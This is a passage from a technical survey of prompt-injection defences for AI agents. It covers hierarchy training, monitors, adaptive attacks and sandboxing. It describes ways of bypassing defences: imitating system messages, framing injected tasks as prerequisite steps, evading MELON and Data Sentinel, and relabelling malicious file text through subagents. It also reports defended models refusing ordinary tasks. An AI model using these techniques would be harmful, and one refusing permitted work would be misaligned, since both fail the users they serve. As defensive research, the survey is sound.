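A marker shows only where a passage begins and ends, so a model processing the middle of a long web page has to keep track of which section it is in. Two methods instead encode the role in every token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token when it enters the model.

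*Instructional Segment Embedding* (2024) trains an embedding for each role during fine-tuning and adds it to the embedding of every token in that role's messages. The word "send" therefore has a different embedding in a user's request than in a web page. *ASIDE* (2025) rotates the embeddings of all data tokens by 90 degrees and leaves those of instruction tokens unchanged, which adds no parameters. Across several Llama, Qwen and Mistral models, this separated instructions from data better than segment embeddings did, with about the same utility, and made injections succeed less often without any safety training.

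Both methods are a sensible response to the finding by Ye and colleagues that models infer roles from writing style, because an attacker can imitate a user's style but cannot choose which embedding the software applies. The model still has to learn to act on that signal, though. ASIDE covers only single exchanges, where the division between instruction and data is clear, and leaves agents, which read many messages in turn, to future work.

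### Training on five levels

In *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Bolliger and Jäger (2026) combined reserved markers, segment embeddings and DPO. They ranked five sources: platform rules (level 0), the developer's system prompt (1), settings for an individual user (2), the user's message (3), and data or tool output (4). Any two sources can conflict, so there are ten kinds of conflict.

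Ordinary DPO treats every violation as equally serious. Bolliger and Jäger subtract a margin δ from the expression inside σ, so the model must favour the right answer more strongly to reach the same loss. If level i should win and level j conflicts with it,

δ = α (j − i)(4 − i), with α = 0.3.

The margin grows with the distance between the two levels and with the rank of the instruction that the model might violate. The experiments also tried a simpler margin, α(j − i), which depends only on distance.

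| Conflict | Distance only | Distance and rank |
|---|---|---|
| Platform rules against tool output | 1.2 | 4.8 |
| Developer's prompt against tool output | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| Platform rules against developer's prompt | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| User's message against tool output | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The last row is a concern for agents because it has the smallest margin of all ten conflicts under the full formula. It covers injected instructions that conflict only with the user's request, which is the basic case of indirect prompt injection.

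The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, and tested it on all ten.

| Training | Conflicts resolved correctly | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.5% | 4.4% |
| Ordinary DPO | 81.4% | 12.0% |
| Margin from distance only | 71.9% | 2.4% |
| Margin from distance only, no segment embeddings | 67.7% | 57.6% |
| Margin from distance and rank | 83.8% | 5.7% |

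The full formula's main benefit over ordinary DPO is that it halves over-refusal. The 2.4-point gain in resolving conflicts comes from a single training run of each version and could be chance.

The improvement over the untrained model is smaller than it appears in the table. The untrained model gave an empty response to about half of the conflict prompts, probably because it had never seen the new markers. When Bolliger and Jäger presented the same conflicts as plain text, it resolved 66.0% of them correctly, which is a fairer baseline.

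The segment embeddings mainly reduced over-refusal. Without them, the model refused more than half of harmless requests. Bolliger and Jäger's explanation is that the model could detect marked sections in a prompt but could not identify the level of each one, so it refused by default. Their experiment excluded tool calls and other real actions, and they did not test attacks adapted to the method.

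### How SecAlign disabled agents

*Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025; since revised with 2026 models) applied the SecAlign method to the much larger Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and tested the resulting model as an agent. On AgentDojo, the share of tasks it completed with no attack present fell from 59.8% to 6.2%. The attack success rate fell from 14.7% to zero, but an agent that does almost nothing is also unlikely to carry out an attacker's instructions.

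The researchers traced much of the damage to where the injections were placed. SecAlign had always put the injected instruction at the end of the data, so the model could score well in training by ignoring whatever instruction came last. But when an agent starts work, the last instruction is the user's request. A model trained this way returned an empty message when asked to read a file of landlord's notices and adjust a rent payment.

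Meta-SecAlign puts about half of the injections at the beginning of the data. It also replaces the training answers, which came from an obsolete OpenAI model, with answers that the undefended Llama model wrote itself. The preferred answer is the model's own response to the clean input, so the training doesn't also teach it another model's style. The two changes depend on each other:

| Version of Llama-3.3-70B | AgentDojo tasks completed, no attack | AgentDojo attack success rate |
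|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 59.8% | 14.7% |
| Original SecAlign | 6.2% | 0% |
| Own answers, injections always last | 15.5% | 0% |
| Old answers, varied positions | 15.5% | 0% |
| GPT-5's answers, varied positions | 57.7% | 7.7% |
| Own answers, varied positions (Meta-SecAlign) | 84.5% | 1.9% |

GPT-5 is a far stronger model than Llama, yet its answers gave worse protection than Llama's own.

The rise from 59.8% to 84.5% occurred only with this Llama model, which often failed to produce a usable tool call or repeated calls in a loop. The training happened to remove both problems, and the researchers don't know why. The rise therefore does not show that the defence makes agents more capable.

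Their results on other models are better evidence of how much the training reduces task completion. Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B, released in April 2026, completed 89.7% of the tasks before training and 87.6% afterwards, while the attack success rate fell from 26.7% to 2.2%. Task completion fell by one and two percentage points in two other models. There were 97 tasks, so each of these losses is only one or two tasks. The researchers trained and tested the Qwen model with its reasoning switched off, and suggest that reasoning models will need reinforcement learning instead.

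Meta-SecAlign also helped models handle harmless text that looks like an instruction. When asked to rephrase commands without carrying them out, the trained Llama model succeeded 78.9% of the time, compared with 19.8% for the original model.

AgentDojo can't fully measure how much the training reduces a model's usefulness, however, because ignoring every instruction in a tool result lowers a model's score only a little. Wang and colleagues found that the field's benchmarks generally share this weakness and favour defences that suppress the context an agent needs. The attack success rates here also come from static attacks, and Chen and colleagues concede that strong adaptive attacks still defeat the model.

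### The Autonomy Tax

Li and Zhao argue in *The Autonomy Tax* (March 2026) that this kind of training makes agents unreliable in general. They ran defended and undefended models on AgentDojo's 97 user tasks with a limit of ten steps. They used no real attacks, but added phrases that sounded like attacks to about 30% of tool results. They also recorded whether each model's first action was valid. That action comes before any tool result, so suspicious content cannot explain a failure there.

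| Model | Valid first action | Finished within ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, undefended | 96.9% | 86.6% |
| Llama 3 8B, StruQ | 22.7% | 80.4% |
| Llama 3 8B, SecAlign | 52.6% | 63.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Meta-SecAlign | 94.8% | 85.6% |
| Mistral 7B, undefended | 97.9% | 50.5% |
| Mistral 7B, StruQ | 23.7% | 14.4% |
| Mistral 7B, SecAlign | 53.6% | 1.0% |

The StruQ models mostly produced malformed actions, while the SecAlign models refused. When one user asked for a quarterly report in a documents folder, the defended model replied that it could not access files, although its prompt listed the tools for doing so.

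A single-turn test misses such failures because it requires only one written answer, not a valid tool call. It also counts a mistaken refusal only once. In an agent, the harness treats a refusal as a recoverable error and prompts the model to try again. If the model has learned a general aversion to the task, it keeps refusing until it runs out of steps. One Mistral agent checked a bank balance correctly and then produced no action nine times in a row. Even without retries, a model that wrongly refuses 5% of the time at each step and can't recover would complete a ten-step task only about 60% of the time (0.95^10).

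Retries rescued many of the Llama runs. The StruQ version failed its first step on 77% of tasks but still finished 80% of them, so a failed first step does less harm than Li and Zhao suggest. "Finished" probably doesn't mean "succeeded", though. For every model, the rates for finishing and timing out add up to 100%, which leaves no room for runs that ended with a wrong answer. Also, 86.6% would be a remarkable success rate for an 8-billion-parameter model when the undefended 70-billion-parameter one reached 59.8%.

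A bigger problem with the SecAlign rows is that they come from a version Li and Zhao trained themselves. In their sample training example, the preferred answer is a refusal that warns of adversarial instructions, whereas in the original method it completes the user's task and ignores the injection. A model trained on refusals can be expected to refuse, so these rows are weak evidence about the method as published. The fall to 6.2% in Chen and colleagues' own test is stronger evidence that the original SecAlign harmed agents.

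The paper also includes a security test in which the Llama model refused 82.7% of attacks before SecAlign training and 26.7% after it. Li and Zhao built the test to show particular failures, and they chose 160 of its 289 attacks because an undefended model had refused them and a defended one had complied. The drop in refusals is therefore partly due to how they selected the attacks.

Meta-SecAlign, the only defence that Li and Zhao took ready-made from its developers, finished almost as many tasks as the undefended model, although the two models were based on slightly different versions of Llama. Together, the two papers support the conclusion that training can ruin an agent without lowering its chat scores, and that choosing the training examples carefully avoids most of the damage on the tasks tested so far. This is narrower than the claim in Li and Zhao's subtitle that "defence training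 breaks LLM agents".

### Where a reasoning model goes wrong

A model that breaks the instruction hierarchy may have overlooked an instruction, ranked the instructions wrongly, or reached the right decision and then not acted on it. Kariyappa and Suh separated these failures in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (June 2026) by reading the reasoning that some models write before they answer.

They started with test items in which a user's message conflicts with a system message, and inserted zero, four or eight harmless exchanges between the two. A program checked each final answer. When an answer broke the system message's rule, an evaluator model compared the reasoning with the known conflict and recorded the first stage that had failed:

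1. identification, if the reasoning left out or misstated a relevant instruction;
2. conflict resolution, if it found the instructions but let the wrong one win;
3. realisation, if it reached the right decision but the answer did not follow it.

The weakest stage differed between models. With formatting rules, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B mostly failed at conflict resolution when the two messages were adjacent, but as the conversation grew, it increasingly failed to identify the system's rule. On safety items, such as protecting a secret code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 mostly failed at realisation. In one item, a model's reasoning included the rule against revealing the code, but its response rewrote the system message as pseudocode with the code included.

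This diagnosis relies on the model's written reasoning, which Kariyappa and Suh acknowledge may not faithfully show how the model reached its answer. The diagnosis is still useful to developers, because more practice at ranking instructions won't help a model that has lost track of one of them.

A small experiment suggested a fix that needs no training. The system message told Gemma-4-31B-IT, an open-weight Google model, to reply only in English, and the user's last message asked for French. The model obeyed the system message 61.7% of the time when one exchange separated the two messages, and never when eight did. But when asked directly whether the request conflicted with a higher-ranking instruction, or whether its reply had broken one, it was almost always right.

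Kariyappa and Suh turned these two questions into monitors. The input monitor is a second run of the same model that looks for conflicts while the first run drafts a response. If it finds a conflict, the harness discards the draft, adds a warning and starts again. The output monitor checks the finished draft and has the model rewrite it if necessary. On harmless requests, the input monitor increased the median response time by 17% and the output monitor by 48%.

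The output monitor cut violations of formatting rules by 81% to 99% across Gemma, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3. On AgentDojo, either monitor reduced the attack success rate on Gemma from 3.69% to zero without reducing utility. The monitors helped less when another model revised its attacks over up to eight rounds. Against these attacks, the input monitor cut successful attacks on GPT-5.3 by 45% and the output monitor by 30%, with smaller gains for Claude.

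In most of the attacks that succeeded despite the input monitor, the monitor had detected the conflict. The harness then warned the model and let it try again, but the model still complied with the attack. Blocking the response would have stopped those attacks, but the user's task would also have failed whenever the monitor raised a false alarm.

### When the label is wrong

All of these training methods assume that the harness labels each message correctly. Chen and colleagues state this assumption and say their model offers no protection when the agent must decide for itself which text to trust.

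Li and Zhao call this circular, because a developer would have to know that a passage was hostile before labelling it as untrusted. The objection fails for tool results, because the harness labels text by its source and can identify which text a tool returned. The objection is stronger when a user pastes a stranger's email into a request, since the whole message then carries the user's authority.

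Harnesses themselves can also obscure where text came from. *When Context Gets Root* (He, Chen and colleagues, August 2026) studied coding agents that delegate work to subagents, which are further runs of a model with a fresh context. The main agent writes the task, and the harness presents it to the subagent as a user message. If the task came from a hostile file, text that entered as tool output now has the same authority as a user's request.

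In one case, a file contained a request for OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.5, to start a program that would give outsiders control of the machine. The agent inspected the program, recognised the danger and declined. When the same request reached a subagent as a user message, the subagent carried it out. A second model, which some harnesses use to review risky actions, rated the action as high-risk but approved it because the record appeared to show that the user had asked for it.

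He and colleagues tested six coding harnesses with 13 harmful goals, allowing up to ten attempts at each goal. Three known injection techniques that left the text labelled as tool output achieved none of the goals on three harnesses, including Codex and Claude Code, and at most seven on any other. When the harness relabelled the text, the attackers achieved all 13 goals on all six. Automatic review, available on three harnesses, blocked every attack that used the ordinary techniques but did not prevent any of the 13 goals once the text was relabelled. Stored goals and scheduled tasks caused the same problem wherever the researchers tested them, because the harness later gives the model the saved text as a user message.

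More hierarchy training would not fix this, because the subagent was already obeying the label it received. The obvious rule is that a harness never gives text a higher rank than it had when it first arrived. That is easy to apply to a copied passage but harder with a delegated task, which the main agent writes by combining the user's request with what it has read. If the harness labels the task as tool output, a well-trained subagent may ignore it. If the harness labels it as a user message, any instruction that the main agent picked up from a file gains the user's authority.

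## Tests by attackers who adapt to the defence

Meta-SecAlign's low attack success rate on AgentDojo was measured against attacks that were older than the defence, but a real attacker can study a defence and adapt to it. Security engineers therefore assume that the attacker knows the system's design, a rule that goes back to the nineteenth-century cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs, and ask whether the defence still works. This assumption is realistic for prompt injection because researchers publish their defences, several filters are free to download, and anyone can sign up to use the same commercial model as the victim.

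### What adversarial examples taught

Machine-learning researchers had already seen this happen with image classifiers. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a model misclassifies it, such as a photograph with small changes to its pixels. Researchers published many defences against these in the 2010s, and others regularly broke them with variants of simple, well-known attacks.

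In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), a group that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, apply that history to language models. They point out that adding a detector had not protected image classifiers, because an attacker could search for an input that fooled both. Training on a fixed set of attacks had not worked well either. The training that made classifiers robust generated new attacks against the current model at every step, and it protected only against those kinds of attack. IH-Challenge is close to that method because its attacker is in the training loop, while StruQ and SecAlign train on examples prepared in advance.

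Text is harder than images to attack with an algorithm. A program can change a pixel by a tiny amount and measure the effect, so efficient algorithms soon beat any human at fooling image classifiers. Words can't be changed by tiny amounts, and changing one can alter a model's behaviour unpredictably. GCG, the best-known attack that uses a language model's gradients (the internal signals that show how each change would affect the output), takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to optimise a 20-token suffix. Skilled people often do better by trial and error. Without a strong and efficient attack to run, most researchers tested their defences on old lists of attack prompts or ran a generic attack with little compute. Nasr and colleagues consider this testing worse than adversarial testing was a decade earlier.

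### Four kinds of attacker

Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences, ten against prompt injection and two against jailbreaks. All their attacks repeated the same loop: propose some text, score how close it came to the goal, and use the best attempts to propose better ones. The attacks differed in how they proposed text and in what the attacker could see.

- The gradient attacker ran GCG, which needs full access to the model's weights. The researchers used it on only one defence because they found such attacks unreliable.
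- The reinforcement-learning attacker was a language model without safety training. It got five tries per session, with the target's output and a score after each, and its weights changed as it learned. It had read the methods section of the paper on the defence. Its scores drew on the probabilities that the target assigned to particular words, which many commercial services hide.
- The search attacker used Gemini 2.5 Pro to rewrite earlier attempts, while another model rated each attempt from 1 to 10. It saw the agent's output and, for filters, the filter's confidence score. It could make up to 800 queries per scenario.
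- The human attackers took part in an online contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. They watched the agent's reasoning and tool calls, but nobody told them which model they faced or whether it had a defence.

### How the twelve defences did

Seven of the defences can be added to an existing model, so the researchers tested each on several models, running the search attacker on 80 AgentDojo cases. The table covers two of those models. The static attack is AgentDojo's standard template, and the utility figures come from runs without an attack.

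| Defence | Utility, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Static attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search attack, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 49% |
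| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 71% |

The static attack never succeeded on GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence, so any of these defences would have received a perfect score on that model in a test that used only the standard template. The search attacker, however, succeeded against the undefended model in three quarters of cases.

Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching both change the prompt. Spotlighting uses special markers to separate trusted from untrusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Nasr and colleagues report that static attacks succeed as little as 1% of the time against these defences, while adaptive attacks succeed more than 95% of the time. The 1% comes from combining Spotlighting with Meta-SecAlign, which already resisted the static attack template. The search attacker succeeded 99% of the time against the same combination. On Gemini,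 Spotlighting barely changed the success rate of static attacks, so adaptive attacks had little protection to overcome. Spotlighting may have helped GPT-5 Mini, where the search attacker's success rate fell from 75% to 47%. The researchers believe a bigger attack budget would close the gap, but they did not test this.

Attackers often got past Prompt Sandwiching by presenting their task as a step the agent had to finish before it could do what the user wanted. Reminding the agent of the user's request does not stop this, because the agent treats the attacker's task as part of that request. The third prompting defence, RPO, adds a prompt optimised to prevent jailbreaks. Reinforcement learning attacks succeeded against it 98% of the time, and gradient-based attacks 96%.

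The trained models did no better. StruQ's developers had tested whether an attacker could make the model print a fixed phrase, and the reinforcement-learning attacker did so in every case, mostly by imitating a system message. Against Meta-SecAlign, the search attacker succeeded in 96% of cases, compared with 100% for the undefended Llama model. The training raised the median number of queries before the first success from 14 to 37, which is still very few for a program to send. Circuit Breakers, a training method against jailbreaks, failed every time.

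Three of the four filters are small classifiers trained on known attacks, and the fourth is Google's proprietary Model Armor. Much of the text that got past them read like office procedure, such as a note telling staff how to log a certain kind of change. A filter that reads only the note can't check whether the company really has that rule, and a filter strict enough to block the note would also block a lot of real correspondence. PIGuard resisted the attacks best, but it also almost halved Gemini's utility. The 71% here is far above the 28.0% that Ma and colleagues measured for the same filter, probably in part because this attacker also saw the filter's confidence score and could tell whether a failed attempt had come close.

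Data Sentinel and MELON rely on a check that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about. Data Sentinel asks a second model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming text. If the model doesn't repeat the key, the text has presumably taken control of it, and the system rejects the text. The reinforcement-learning attacker did badly at first, then found a few texts that partly worked and quickly refined them. Its final attacks redefined the user's task without disrupting the key check, and they bypassed the defence in every case.

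MELON runs the agent twice, replacing the user's request in the second run with a request to summarise the tool results. If the same tool call appears in both runs, the text in the tool results must have caused it. Without a description of MELON, the search attacker succeeded against it 76% of the time on a Llama model, because some of its attacks happened to trigger the tool call only in the first run. When given a description, the attacker soon wrote instructions that exempted any agent that was summarising, and its success rate rose to 95%.

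### People against programs

The contest consisted of 40 challenges, each with one AgentDojo user task and one attacker goal. Participants beat all of them. They scored more for shorter attacks, and whoever found the shortest one for each challenge won $200, so people kept refining attacks that already worked.

The share of successful submissions is a poor measure of a defence in such a contest. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, 23.8% of submissions succeeded with the PromptGuard filter and 9.3% without it. The filter is unlikely to have made the model easier to attack, but different people with different amounts of patience attempted the two challenges. The results for MELON are more encouraging. The success rate on Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning fell from 11.1% to 0.4%, although participants still defeated the defence.

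Human participants and the search attacker both attempted 29 of the scenarios. At least one participant succeeded in each of the 29, while the search attacker succeeded in 69% of them. This comparison favours the humans, because up to several hundred people worked on each scenario and the program had a single run. Of the three people who each attempted all 29, only one beat the program, with a success rate of 75%. A company that tests its agent only with an automated attacker will therefore miss some attacks that a determined group of people would find, and paying for a few human testers may not be enough to find them either.

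### What the study leaves open

Nasr and colleagues note that the success rates cannot be used to rank the defences, because the benchmarks, models and attackers varied. They deliberately gave the attackers plenty of computing power to find out whether a defence could be broken at all, and they argue that a defence should not count as secure if a day of computing on a cluster of graphics processors can break it. That is a fair standard for a claim of near-zero risk, but it is little help in estimating how many real attackers a defence would deter. The automated attackers also knew exactly which task the user had set, and an attack counted as a success even if the user's task failed and the user might have noticed.

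The researchers did not test defences such as CaMeL, which fix the agent's plan before it reads any untrusted text. Their attacks would have been certain to fail against these defences in most of the chosen scenarios. They add that such designs suit only some tasks and noticeably reduce utility. The study is strong evidence against defences that depend on a model recognising or resisting hostile text, but it provides no evidence against isolation.

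### Automated attackers in 2026

How strong an automated attacker is depends a great deal on how its developers train it. Strong defences cause a particular difficulty, as Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *PISmith*, explain. A common training algorithm called GRPO has the attacker write a group of injections for one task, and gives each a score r of 1 if it works and 0 if it doesn't. Injection i then gets the weight

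Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / σ

where r̄ is the average score in the group and σ the standard deviation. A positive weight makes the attacker more likely to write similar text, and a negative weight makes it less likely. If all ten injections in a group fail, every weight is zero and the attacker learns nothing. If one works, it gets a weight of 3 and each of the nine failures gets −0.33. Together the failures count for as much as the success, although a failure reveals very little about what would have worked. The attacker also tends to copy its first few successes until everything it writes looks the same, and then it stops finding new ones.

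PISmith adds a reward for variety when the attacker's writing becomes too uniform, and gives successes up to about five times as much weight when they are rare. The researchers used this method to train a 4-billion-parameter attacker on 100 question-answering examples, then tested it against an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta-SecAlign. Across 13 benchmarks, 12 of which were not used to train the attacker, single attempts succeeded 87% of the time, and at least one of ten attempts almost always succeeded. Single attempts succeeded 5% of the time with ordinary GRPO and 11% with TAP, an established search method. A developer who had tested the model with only GRPO or TAP could have concluded that it withstood adaptive attacks.

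PISmith did less well against agents, where the attacker has to get the right tool called with the right values. Against GPT-5-nano on AgentDojo, it succeeded on 24% of single attempts and in 38% of cases within ten attempts, while none of the benchmark's own attack templates exceeded 2%. When Yin and colleagues added training examples from AgentDyn, the rates rose to 52% and 75%. These figures are probably a little high because the test included AgentDojo's office tasks, which the attacker had trained on. GPT-5-nano was also the smallest model in its family. The increase still suggests the first rates were low more because the attacker was poorly prepared than because the model was robust.

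*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* has the best evidence of automated attacks doing poorly. The researchers adapted GCG and TAP to AgentDojo and ran them on 80 pairings of a user task with an attacker goal. On Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, TAP succeeded 45.2% of the time and GCG 24.1%. In a smaller comparison, replacing tokens at random worked about as well as using GCG's gradient to choose them, so access to the model's weights gave the attacker little advantage.

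Against GPT-5, TAP succeeded only 4.7% of the time. An attacker can't run GCG directly on GPT-5 because its weights are secret. Attacks that GCG optimised on open models succeeded against GPT-5 less than 1% of the time. They also mostly failed against Claude Sonnet 4.5, but kept much of their effect on larger Qwen models. TAP also developed attack text to work across many tasks. This text never succeeded against GPT-5 in the travel setting, which the researchers had not used to develop it.

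But the 4.7% is an average over every run of every attack. When the researchers made four separate attempts to develop an attack, at least one worked at least once on 30% of the task pairs. That measure is closer to the one used by Nasr and colleagues, who count a scenario as broken once any attack succeeds. They also used a larger search and a different target, GPT-5 Mini, so their 75% does not contradict the lower figures.

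The skill of the attacking model mattered most. When GPT-5-mini wrote the general-purpose attacks instead of GPT-5, their success rate against GPT-5 fell from 4.7% to 0.4%. Safety training also made GPT-5-mini a less effective attacker, because it often refused to write attacks and sometimes wrote injections that warned the target not to trust them. Attackers with better models, or models without safety training, would not have these problems, so low success rates with one year's attacking model are a poor guide to how well a defence will hold up the next year.

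### From one attempt to a hundred

Companies now publish attack success rates for their own models. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 in Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% within 100 adaptive attempts. If every attempt had an independent 0.1% chance, the rate after 100 would be about 9.5% (1 − 0.999^100).

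As with Opus 4.5, the measured figure can be lower because scenarios differ. Suppose that 92% of scenarios are impossible to break and that each attempt on the other 8% has a 1.25% chance of success. The average success rate for a single attempt is still 0.1%. After 100 attempts on each scenario, the attacker has broken about 72% of the vulnerable ones (1 − 0.9875^100), which is 5.7% of the total. Any variation in how easily scenarios break lowers the figure in this way, because more of the later attempts go to scenarios that are already broken or never will be.

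Successful attacks can cluster tightly, as they did in Anthropic's tests of computer use, in which the agent operates a graphical interface. Claude Opus 5 faced 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios, and five of the 2,800 attempts succeeded, all in the same scenario. If the success rate had been the same in every scenario, five successes would be expected to fall across about four of them.

Rounding also matters, because a true single-attempt rate of 0.06% would round to 0.1% and give 5.8% after 100 independent attempts, even if the rate were the same in every scenario. Adaptation instead raises the success rate over repeated attempts, since an attacker who learns from failures has a better chance on the hundredth attempt than on the first. Developers therefore have to measure the risk from a persistent attacker, because they can't calculate it from the single-attempt rate alone. The measurement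 holds only for the attacker and the number of attempts tested.

### Rates for the models of September 2026

The system cards for Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both from September 2026, include results on a newer Gray Swan benchmark for indirect prompt injection. It covers coding, tool use and computer use, and its roughly 1,800 attacks come from public competitions. The rates below estimate how often an attacker would succeed at least once in 15 attempts.

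| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 6.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% |

Models have clearly improved, since GPT-5.6 Sol is the direct predecessor of GPT-6 Astra. But these attacks are fixed, and Gray Swan chose them because they had worked on several other models. Attacks tailored to a model make it score worse, so Anthropic reports results only for models that the competitions did not target. This makes the comparison fairer, but it leaves out attacks aimed at the models being tested.

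GPT-6 Astra improved much more on OpenAI's internal tests than on Gray Swan's external benchmark. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the share of indirect injections that succeeded in its own automated tests fell eighteenfold, from 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.21% for Astra. On Gray Swan's benchmark it fell about threefold. OpenAI had used its GPT-Red approach both to train Astra and to test it internally, so the external benchmark is probably the better guide to how Astra handles unfamiliar kinds of attack.

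Anthropic also published tests with Shade, an automated attacker. Gray Swan trains Shade on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, then runs it against newer ones, with 200 attempts per scenario. In September, Anthropic added results for a stronger version of Shade, trained for longer on more varied attacks. Each table cell shows the share of attempts that succeeded, then the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. All three models had reasoning switched on.

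| Model | Earlier Shade | Stronger Shade | Stronger Shade, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.3%, 31 of 40 | 56.9%, 38 of 40 | 12.8%, 36 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.7%, 27 of 40 | 90.9%, 40 of 40 | 18.2%, 40 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3%, 7 of 40 | 19.5%, 36 of 40 | 15.8%, 35 of 40 |

The attack success rate against Opus 5 rose from 2.7% to 90.9% solely because the attacker improved. In February, VentureBeat had reported that Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a coding test, which readers could easily have taken to mean that injection was no longer a problem for coding agents.

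The probes in the last column are an extra safeguard that checks tool results for injected instructions before the model acts on them. They stopped most of the individual attacks that would otherwise have succeeded against Fable 5.1 and Opus 5, but hardly reduced the number of scenarios that an attacker with 200 attempts could break. Anthropic calls the test deliberately permissive, because Shade trains on the same scenarios it is tested on, and real attackers rarely know the target so well or get so many attempts before someone notices.

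The rates for Fable 5.1 also partly reflect an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which handles any request that a classifier flags as a cybersecurity risk. In the stronger Shade test, about 64% of requests went to Opus 4.8, and every successful attack was on that model. The lack of successful attacks in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself is a good sign, but the classifier had already removed the requests that looked most like hacking, which may also have been the most dangerous injections. The combined rate is the relevant one for users of the product, because they get both models.

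### Across millions of runs

An attack success rate that looks negligible for one user can mean regular losses for a large service. Suppose a company's agents complete a million runs a day and one run in a thousand includes an injection. At a success rate of 0.1%, one attack succeeds each day on average. If the attacker can place the text where the agents will read it on every run, for example in a popular software package, the average rises to a thousand a day.

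A further problem is that the runs behind these averages are not independent. All the agents use the same model, so a text that works on one may work on many others. An attacker can test texts on a private account, discard a thousand failures, and send only the one that worked. That text's success rate may be far above 0.1%. In Anthropic's example, an attacker who sends one successful email to a thousand inboxes compromises every agent that summarises it.

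Attackers can't rehearse under exactly the conditions they will face, because they don't know what each user will ask, what else is in the mailbox or which safeguards are switched on. General-purpose attacks on GPT-5 failed completely in an unfamiliar setting. Rehearsing on a commercial model also sends every failed attempt to the company that runs it, which may notice. But an attacker who targets one company and knows roughly how its staff use their agent can rehearse on something close to the real task.

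## Guarantees from system design: isolating code, files, network and credentials

Execution isolation sets limits in ordinary software outside the model, so an agent following injected instructions can still do only what those limits allow. An attacker who can test prompts repeatedly will often find one that deceives the model, but the prompt cannot change which files the operating system lets a program open.

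### The guarantee and its conditions

Isolation offers a conditional guarantee: whatever the model reads, the process cannot reach X. A process is a running program, here one that the agent has started, and X might be a file, a password or a server on the internet. The guarantee prevents a harm if three conditions hold:

- the isolation software is sound, so no bug lets the process out;
- the policy leaves no other route to X;
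- the harm requires X.

This guarantee covers every possible text, which a test result can't do, because the argument for it doesn't depend on what the model reads or writes. Even if an attacker controlled the model completely, the process couldn't reach X.

The second condition is usually the hardest to check, because a route can pass through other programs. Suppose a process has no internet access but can edit the script that runs whenever the user opens a terminal. Anything it adds to that script will later run with the user's full access. To work out what a process can reach, a defender has to start with what the policy allows directly, add what other programs will do with the files the process writes and the requests it sends, and repeat that step until nothing new turns up.

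### From operating-system sandboxes to virtual machines

To open a file or network connection, a program must make a system call, which is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. Isolation mechanisms differ mainly in how much of the host computer's kernel the isolated code can still call. This matters because a bug in any of those calls might let the code take over the machine.

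An operating-system sandbox runs the code on the host's kernel with fewer rights. On macOS, Seatbelt applies a set of rules to a program and everything it starts. Linux has several tools that developers combine. Bubblewrap uses namespaces, which give a process its own view of the files, the network or the other processes on the machine, so it can't access anything outside that view. Seccomp blocks chosen system calls. Landlock lets any process give up some of its own file and network rights without administrator access (Salaün 2026, *Landlock*).

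A container, such as those made with Docker, combines namespaces and seccomp with limits on memory and processor time. It still uses the host's kernel, so blocking more system calls makes it safer but breaks programs that need them, as *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) explains. A trivial Linux program uses 15 different calls, while a typical Ubuntu installation needs 224. Nobody knows in advance which programs a coding agent will run, so the filter has to let most calls through. Docker's default filter blocks about 44, according to Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents*.

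Google's gVisor avoids much of this dilemma by putting a second kernel between the code and the host. This kernel is an ordinary program that reimplements Linux's system calls. In an example from the gVisor documentation, when a process requests its own identification number, gVisor looks the number up in its own table and returns it without calling the host's kernel. gVisor has to call the host for some other requests, but it uses a small set of calls and never passes one straight through. An attacker would need to exploit gVisor and then the host's kernel, and the two share no code. Pure computation runs at full speed, but programs that constantly open and close files can run 10 to 200 times slower, which could affect a coding agent that builds large projects.

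A virtual machine runs its own complete kernel on simulated hardware, and the processor helps enforce the boundary around it. This boundary is designed to hold even if the code inside takes over that kernel. To escape, the code would then have to exploit the software that runs the virtual machine. QEMU, a common choice for this software, has more than 1.4 million lines of code. Amazon wrote Firecracker, which has about 50,000 lines, to replace it. Both also rely on KVM, a part of Linux with another 120,000 lines, so switching to Firecracker cuts the total by nearly 90%. Firecracker starts a small virtual machine, or microVM, in under 125 milliseconds and adds less than 5 MB of memory. That delay hardly matters for an agent that waits seconds for each response from its model.

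| Mechanism | Examples | What the isolated code shares with the host | What an escape requires |
|---|---|---|---|
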